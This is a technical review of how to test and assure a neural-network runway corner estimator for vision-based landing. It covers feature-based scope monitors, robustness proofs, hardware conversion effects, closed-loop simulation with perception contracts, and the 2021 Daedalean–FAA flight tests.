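A feature can score high without affecting the output. If it is equally strong in every patch, it adds the same amount to every patch's value, and soft-argmax cancels that amount out. Removing one feature at a time and measuring how far the corners move would be a more direct test, which Valentin and colleagues leave to future work.

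Features labelled as content may also respond to things other than the runway. The researchers warn that a feature tied to something all four sources share, such as clear skies, would be wrongly counted as content. That could happen here, because LARDv2 shows only clear daylight. Long, straight pavement edges also appear in all four sources, and they belong to taxiways as well as runways. A network could therefore rely entirely on content features and still place a corner on a taxiway.

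### A monitor built from 34 features

Valentin and colleagues also use the features during operation to decide whether to trust an image. They call an image out of model scope if the features that the network relies on are missing. This definition is more specific than the one behind the model-scope monitor that Dario and colleagues tested, though both are based on internal features.

The monitor averages the patch embeddings, giving more weight to the patches that most influence the corner estimates, and finds the eight features that best describe the average. Each feature has a learned score that cannot be negative, and the monitor adds up the scores of the features present. If no features are present, it rejects the image. Training pushes most scores to zero, and in the reported example about 34 of the 512 features kept positive scores. Of these, 78% were content features, compared with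 the 50% expected by chance.

The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The good images were crops containing the runway, and the bad ones were crops from the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame.

This contrast is easy because it depends mostly on whether a runway is present, which the runway finder earlier in the chain should already have determined. The dangerous case is an image in which the runway is plainly visible but the estimator puts a corner in the wrong place, and the experiment has no category for such images. A minority of the test images have large corner errors, so the data for a better test already exist. Researchers could take only the crops that contain a runway and check whether the monitor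 gives lower scores to those with large corner errors.

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 may also have to reject many good images to catch nearly all the bad ones. If the scores of good and bad images followed Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a monitor with this AUROC that missed only 1 bad image in 100 would reject about 44% of the good ones. The real scores may separate differently in the tails, so the miss rate at a usable threshold can't be calculated from the paper's AUROC.

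The test was not fully independent either. Valentin and colleagues learned the 512 features from the test images, then used 70% of the cropped images to fit the monitor and 30% to evaluate it. They don't say whether images from the same airport could appear in both parts. It would be stricter to learn the features and fit the monitor on the training airports, and use the test airports only for the final evaluation.

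### Comparing both with a held-out test

Verification makes each trial stricter but doesn't add trials. With objects beside the airplane and the basic limits, Luo and Liu proved robustness for 194 of 200 seed images. If those seeds were an independent random sample and the six unproved ones all counted as failures, at most about 6% of similar images would have a harmful blend, at 95% confidence. Sampling alone would give a bound of 1.5% if all 200 passed, but only for randomly chosen blends. Neither figure applies to a new airport, because the seeds don't represent one.

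Verification gives a developer a guarantee about the worst image in each set and, if the verifier is complete, examples to investigate. Proofs are most useful for disturbances that engineers can describe exactly, such as a brightness range or a dead patch of camera pixels. Repeating them after retraining mainly takes computer time. Feature labels are harder to reuse because a retrained network may have different features, which someone would have to inspect.

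Feature analysis could help reviewers anticipate failures on images that the test set lacks. To show that it does, researchers would have to predict failures before observing them. They could train several estimators with one LARDv2 image source left out, measure how much each relies on content features rather than style, and then test it on the missing source. Bougacha and colleagues have already trained runway detectors with a source left out. If the estimators that relied more on style also had larger corner errors on the new source, a reviewer could learn something from the reliance score that the original test error did not show.

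## Testing the deployed model in simulation and flight

Converting the trained network for the aircraft's processor or rewriting the code that crops and resizes the images can shift the corner estimates. Cima and colleagues therefore call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development environment to the operational one.

### The converted network on the target computer

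Training software usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number, but an aircraft's processor may use 8 bits. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so rounding can change a weight between −1 and 1 by up to 0.004. These errors pass through many layers, which makes their effect on a corner's estimated position hard to predict. Soft-argmax can also magnify a small change. On the 16 by 16 grid described earlier, where each cell spans 14 pixels, moving 1% of the soft-argmax weight to a cell five columns away shifts the estimate by $0.01\times5\times14=0.7$ pixels, which is the whole tolerance in the 2 km example.

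A difference in preprocessing can have the same effect even if the network is unchanged. Suppose the aircraft's code shrinks each image by a factor of four and places the pixel centres half an output pixel away from where the training code placed them. Every corner then shifts by 2 pixels in the full frame, and the estimated position at 2 km is 1.3 m off to the side.

Engineers can measure these effects by running both versions on the same images. Let $t$ be the tolerance, $\Delta$ the difference between the two estimates and $\eta$ the largest difference the engineers will accept. Then

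$$P(|e_{\text{deployed}}|>t)\ \le\ P(|e_{\text{trained}}|>t-\eta)+P(|\Delta|>\eta).$$

With $t=0.7$ and $\eta=0.1$ pixels, the trained model has to meet a tolerance of 0.6 pixels, and the engineers count how often the two versions differ by more than 0.1 pixels. They don't need labels for this, so they can use any recording from the aircraft's camera. Both versions receive the same picture, so comparing them can't show the effect of a new camera. The engineers need labelled images from that camera to see its effect.

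Balduzzi and colleagues use a more direct method. They run the deployed model on the training, validation and test images again and look for significant differences. They argue that this reduces the need to prove the training software correct, because the accuracy claim can rest on tests of the deployed model. The argument is sound if the test images played no part in the design.

Cima and colleagues also list execution time and memory use among the properties to verify after deployment. At 70 m/s, an estimate that arrives 0.2 seconds late describes a position 14 m behind the aircraft. In Daedalean's design, each component's execution time is the same for every image, which simplifies the timing analysis. Developers should also repeat the calibration check and the monitor tests on the target hardware, because rounding changes the predicted standard deviations as well as the predicted corner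 positions.

In slides for Acubed, Stoschek (2025) describes tests on a cluster of embedded computers and in a hardware-in-the-loop flight laboratory, where the real computer receives simulated sensor signals. Stoschek labels the accompanying data as illustrative examples, so the slides show a test method rather than results.

### When the network's errors steer the aircraft

A test on stored images is open-loop, because the estimate does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, guidance acts on the estimate, the simulated aircraft moves, and the simulator renders the next image from the new position.

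Let $x_t$ be the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline at step $t$ and $e_t$ the error in its estimate. If guidance removes a fraction $k$ of the estimated offset at each step,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,(x_t+e_t).$$

With $k=0.1$ and a typical error of 4 m, the offset settles to a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{k/(2-k)}$, or about 0.9 m, if the errors are independent from step to step. If the error instead stays at 4 m to the right throughout the approach, the aircraft settles 4 m to the left. Single-image tests would show much the same error size in both cases.

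Errors that depend on position can be worse. Suppose an aircraft is 10 m to the right of the centreline, but the network estimates that it is 5 m to the left, and the network makes the mirror-image mistake on the other side. Guidance then steers the aircraft away from the runway, and the offset grows by 5% per step. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each side, these errors average to zero.

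Balduzzi and colleagues simulated part of the chain. At each time step, they drew an error from a distribution fitted to the validation results, added it to the true runway geometry and ran the filter. This needs no images, so a developer can simulate thousands of approaches with very little computation. The aircraft follows a preset path whatever the filter returns, so the simulation tests only the filter. The test is also slightly too easy, because the simulation draws errors independently, whereas the measured errors persisted for about 3 seconds.

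### Perception contracts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, derive the accuracy required of the perception software from the behaviour of the whole loop. A perception contract gives a set of permitted estimates $M(x)$ for each true state $x$ of the aircraft. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the real software's estimate always lies in $M(x)$, for every state and every lighting condition in scope.
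- Correctness: the aircraft meets its safety requirement whichever estimates in $M(x)$ it receives.

The simulated aircraft follows a 3° path from 2.3 km before touchdown at 10 m/s, much slower than an airliner. A U-Net, a common type of image network, finds keypoints on the runway, and PnP recovers the aircraft's position, yaw and pitch from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, and must abandon the approach if it leaves them.

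The method starts with a wide range of lighting conditions and narrows it:

1. Sample positions and lighting conditions, render an image for each and run the perception software.
2. Fit the centre of $M(x)$ to the estimates by regression, then choose its radius so that a set share of the samples falls inside.
3. Compute the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could enter if each estimate were anywhere in $M(x)$.
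4. If the reachable set stays inside the boxes, stop.
5. If part of it leaves, split the starting positions into smaller groups, remove some of the lighting conditions and fit the contract again.
6. If all of it leaves at some moment, report those starting positions and conditions as a counterexample.

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far a measured share can differ from the true one. For a gap of at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$,

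$$n=\frac{-\ln\delta}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

Li and colleagues wanted 90% of estimates inside the contract, with a gap of one percentage point and 99.9% confidence. This requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000.

The simulations varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of a spotlight representing the sun from −6° to 34° relative to the runway. For one group of starting positions, the method found a safe set of conditions after 12 rounds of narrowing, which removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15.

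It also removed a region where the ambient light was close to normal and the sun was at about 14° to 23°. Glare there made the runway too bright for the network to detect the keypoints. In dim ambient light, the system worked reliably at the same sun angles because the sun supplied the missing light. A test that varied one factor at a time from the normal setting would have found the glare problem but not this exception.

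For a second group of starting positions, the method returned a counterexample. All 30 simulated approaches from it left the boxes.

### Which part is proof

The reachability calculation proves that the simulated aircraft stays inside the boxes when it approaches from the first group of positions, provided that every estimate lies in the contract. Sampling has to support that assumption, but in the final set of conditions, 7.6% of the sampled estimates lay outside the contract.

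Li and colleagues then simulated 30 approaches under the conditions found safe. About 98.6% of the roughly 30,000 estimates lay inside the contract, so an average of about 14 per approach fell outside it. The proof therefore doesn't cover a typical approach. All 30 approaches still stayed inside the boxes, although one left the computed reachable set. Thirty approaches without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence. Under the removed conditions, 8 of 10 approaches left the boxes, so most of that region seems dangerous.

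A single stray estimate usually does little harm, which may be why the simulated approaches did better than the proof requires. To turn this into a guarantee, the contract would have to limit how many estimates in a row may fall outside its bounds, and by how much.

A smaller weakness of the sampling is that the method fits the contract to the samples, while Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling. With 40,000 samples the effect is probably small, and testing the contract on a fresh set would remove it.

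The contract also assumes that an estimate depends only on the current state and lighting, which is no longer true after a Kalman filter, because the filter also uses earlier estimates. Li and colleagues had the same problem in a second case, a racing drone whose software combines successive images, so they sampled along the planned flight path.

All the landing images came from a simulator. Developers could check the same contract in flight by testing whether each estimate lies in $M(x)$, provided they have an accurate record of the aircraft's position.

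### The FAA and Daedalean flights of March 2021

The 18 test approaches in Florida took place over two flights on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff observing. The aircraft was an experimental Cessna 182 with a 12.3-megapixel camera under the right wing. The table follows Balduzzi and colleagues' description, which gives 18 approaches without the landing at the end of each flight:

| Runway | Size | Training approaches | Test approaches |
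|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 975 × 23 m | 25 | 4 |
| Sebastian 23 | 1,226 × 23 m | 2 | 7 |
| Vero Beach 12L | 1,068 × 23 m | None | 4 |
| Vero Beach 12R | 2,229 × 32 m | None | 3 |
| Melbourne 9L | 1,829 × 46 m | 4 | Final landings only |

Balduzzi and colleagues had the network return measures of the runway's shape instead of its corners because trees can hide a corner and a small corner error can cause a large altitude error. The flights are therefore only indirect evidence for a corner estimator. They also did not close an automatic control loop, since a pilot flew the aircraft and the output went to displays.

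On the first approach, to a runway used in training, guidance began about 3.5 km out and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track most of the way. At 2 km, 0.3° corresponds to about 10 m, the assumed uncertainty of the GPS position. GPS was therefore too imprecise to show whether the system could meet the 10 m sideways limit in the earlier example.

Sharp turns caused the system to lose the runway for a few seconds. The onboard computer could run the runway finder only once every 1.4 seconds, and between runs the software had to extrapolate the runway's position. Testing the network on single images would not have revealed this failure.

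On two of the four approaches to Vero Beach 12L, the parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock on to the correct one. According to the main text, the system detected that its uncertainty was very high and gave no guidance. The appendix, which appears to have the labels of the two flights swapped, says instead that on what seem to be the same approaches, the system tracked something outside the runway and gave erroneous guidance. The first account describes a loss of guidance and the second describes potentially hazardously misleading information, so a safety assessor would have to check the recordings to determine which is correct.

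Another error came from an incorrect runway width in the database, which made the estimated distance and height too small but left the approach angle nearly right, as the pinhole formula predicts.

The second flight continued past sunset. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the scene looked to the people aboard. Guidance began about 2.6 km out on the first approach to Sebastian 23 and progressively closer as the light faded, but always more than 1.85 km out. On the final landing, in light well below the system's stated limits, guidance never engaged. FAA pilots remarked that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. Between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

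The flights provide no rejection rate for the out-of-distribution monitor, which was switched off because it was unfinished. Balduzzi and colleagues later tested the monitor on false detections collected in flight. At their chosen setting, it would reject about 1 ordinary image in 28, mainly those in which the runway is very far away, very close or hard to see.

The two Vero Beach runways were the only ones absent from training. Two of the seven approaches there ended without usable guidance. Seven approaches at one airport are too little evidence to estimate how the system would perform at other new airports.

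Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well, that they understood its failures, and that the learning-assurance process provides all the elements of a complete safety assessment, within the project's limited scope. The flights support the narrower claim that the team followed the process on a real landing system and traced most of the failures to specific causes. The team had not built the flight software or hardware to certification standards, and it had no separate test set.

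AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a Daedalean press release, adds that the system detected a runway it had not been trained on from almost 5 km away. Guidance was expected to begin at 3.7 km in the tests, so this result concerns detection rather than positioning accuracy.

### Later flights and the Airbus demonstration

Daedalean's technology has since flown on other aircraft. Warwick's *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean’s AI-Based Visual Awareness System* reports tests on two helicopters in which the system detected other aircraft up to 2.5 nautical miles away and located the helicopter from mapped landscape features, but neither function is landing guidance. AIN reports tests on an Eclipse 550 twinjet fitted with the landing system's cameras. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* provides newer evidence on runway corners, but its real-image scores come from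 stored images rather than closed-loop tests.

Airbus showed a vision-landing application at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026. According to Airbus' *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026), the application uses onboard cameras to analyse runway features in real time and provide a position source independent of ground equipment. In its programme for the fair, Airbus (2026) invited visitors to test their skills in an AI-assisted landing demonstration.

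Airbus publicly demonstrated the function, but its account gives no position errors, failure counts or list of test runways, and describes the technology as "far from commercial certification". SAE's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) later republished Airbus's description.

Airbus also lists the research projects behind the demonstration. ATTOL, which began in 2018, was meant to prove that an aircraft could find its way around an airport using image recognition. Optimate, which began in 2023, used a mock A350 cockpit on wheels, and Airbus plans to end the project with an automated gate-to-gate flight on a real A350. Matthieu Gallas of Airbus calls gathering evidence of performance a "critical long-haul journey" and mentions the limited computing power on board (Wormald, *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*).

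### What operation can add

A fleet in service flies far more approaches than a test programme. If 100 aircraft each fly four approaches a day, they complete 146,000 in a year. If no failures occurred and the approaches were independent, this would put an upper bound of about 1 in 49,000 on the failure rate. That is well below the 1 in 2,000 allowed for the network, but demonstrating a rate of 1 in 20 million would take the same fleet about 400 years.

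Those figures assume that someone notices every failure. A pilot who lands normally may never know that the vision system's position estimate was wrong by 200 m. Operators therefore need an independent reference, such as an instrument landing system, and can run the vision system in the background while the reference guides the aircraft. This evidence will come mostly from well-equipped airports, although the vision system is most useful at less well-equipped ones.

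If the aircraft saves images only when a monitor raises an alarm, the records will leave out mistakes that the estimator made with high confidence and no monitor caught. Engineers can look for these mistakes in a random sample of ordinary approaches, stored with the outputs, software version and reference position.

Some changes in the estimator's errors can be detected without labels or a reference. With four corners and a full-pose fit, the residual statistic $T$ should average 2 if the predicted uncertainties are right. If ageing cameras or worn markings made the errors 20% larger, the average would rise to about 2.9. One image from each of 100 approaches would probably be enough to detect this rise, because the standard error of the average would be 0.2. The check would still miss errors that shift the corners to positions consistent with another pose.

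### When to renew the evidence

The inequality used for the converted network also shows how much of an old model's record applies to a retrained one. If the two models differ by more than 0.1 pixels on only a tiny share of images, most of the record still applies. But developers retrain a model to change its output, so the two may disagree more often. If they disagree on 1 approach in 100, the old record alone can't support a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 for the new model.

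The evidence to renew depends on what changed:

| Change | What developers need to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | Accuracy on fresh test data, calibration, monitor tests, robustness proofs, closed-loop runs and checks on the target computer |
| Same weights, new processor or compiler | Comparison with the old version, accuracy, calibration, monitor tests, proofs and timing |
| New camera or lens | Camera measurements, accuracy on real images, calibration and monitor tests |
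| New runway within the approved conditions | Check of the surveyed corners and, if the approval covers only known runways, test approaches there |
| Wider operating conditions | Data coverage, accuracy and closed-loop runs in the added conditions |

A lower failure count doesn't necessarily make a retrained model safer. Suppose the old model fails on 50 test images, and the new one passes 40 of those but fails on 15 that the old one passed. The total falls to 25, but the 15 new failures may occur in conditions where pilots have learned to trust the system. Engineers should run the monitors on those 15 images before release, because the engineers chose the alarm thresholds using the old model's errors.
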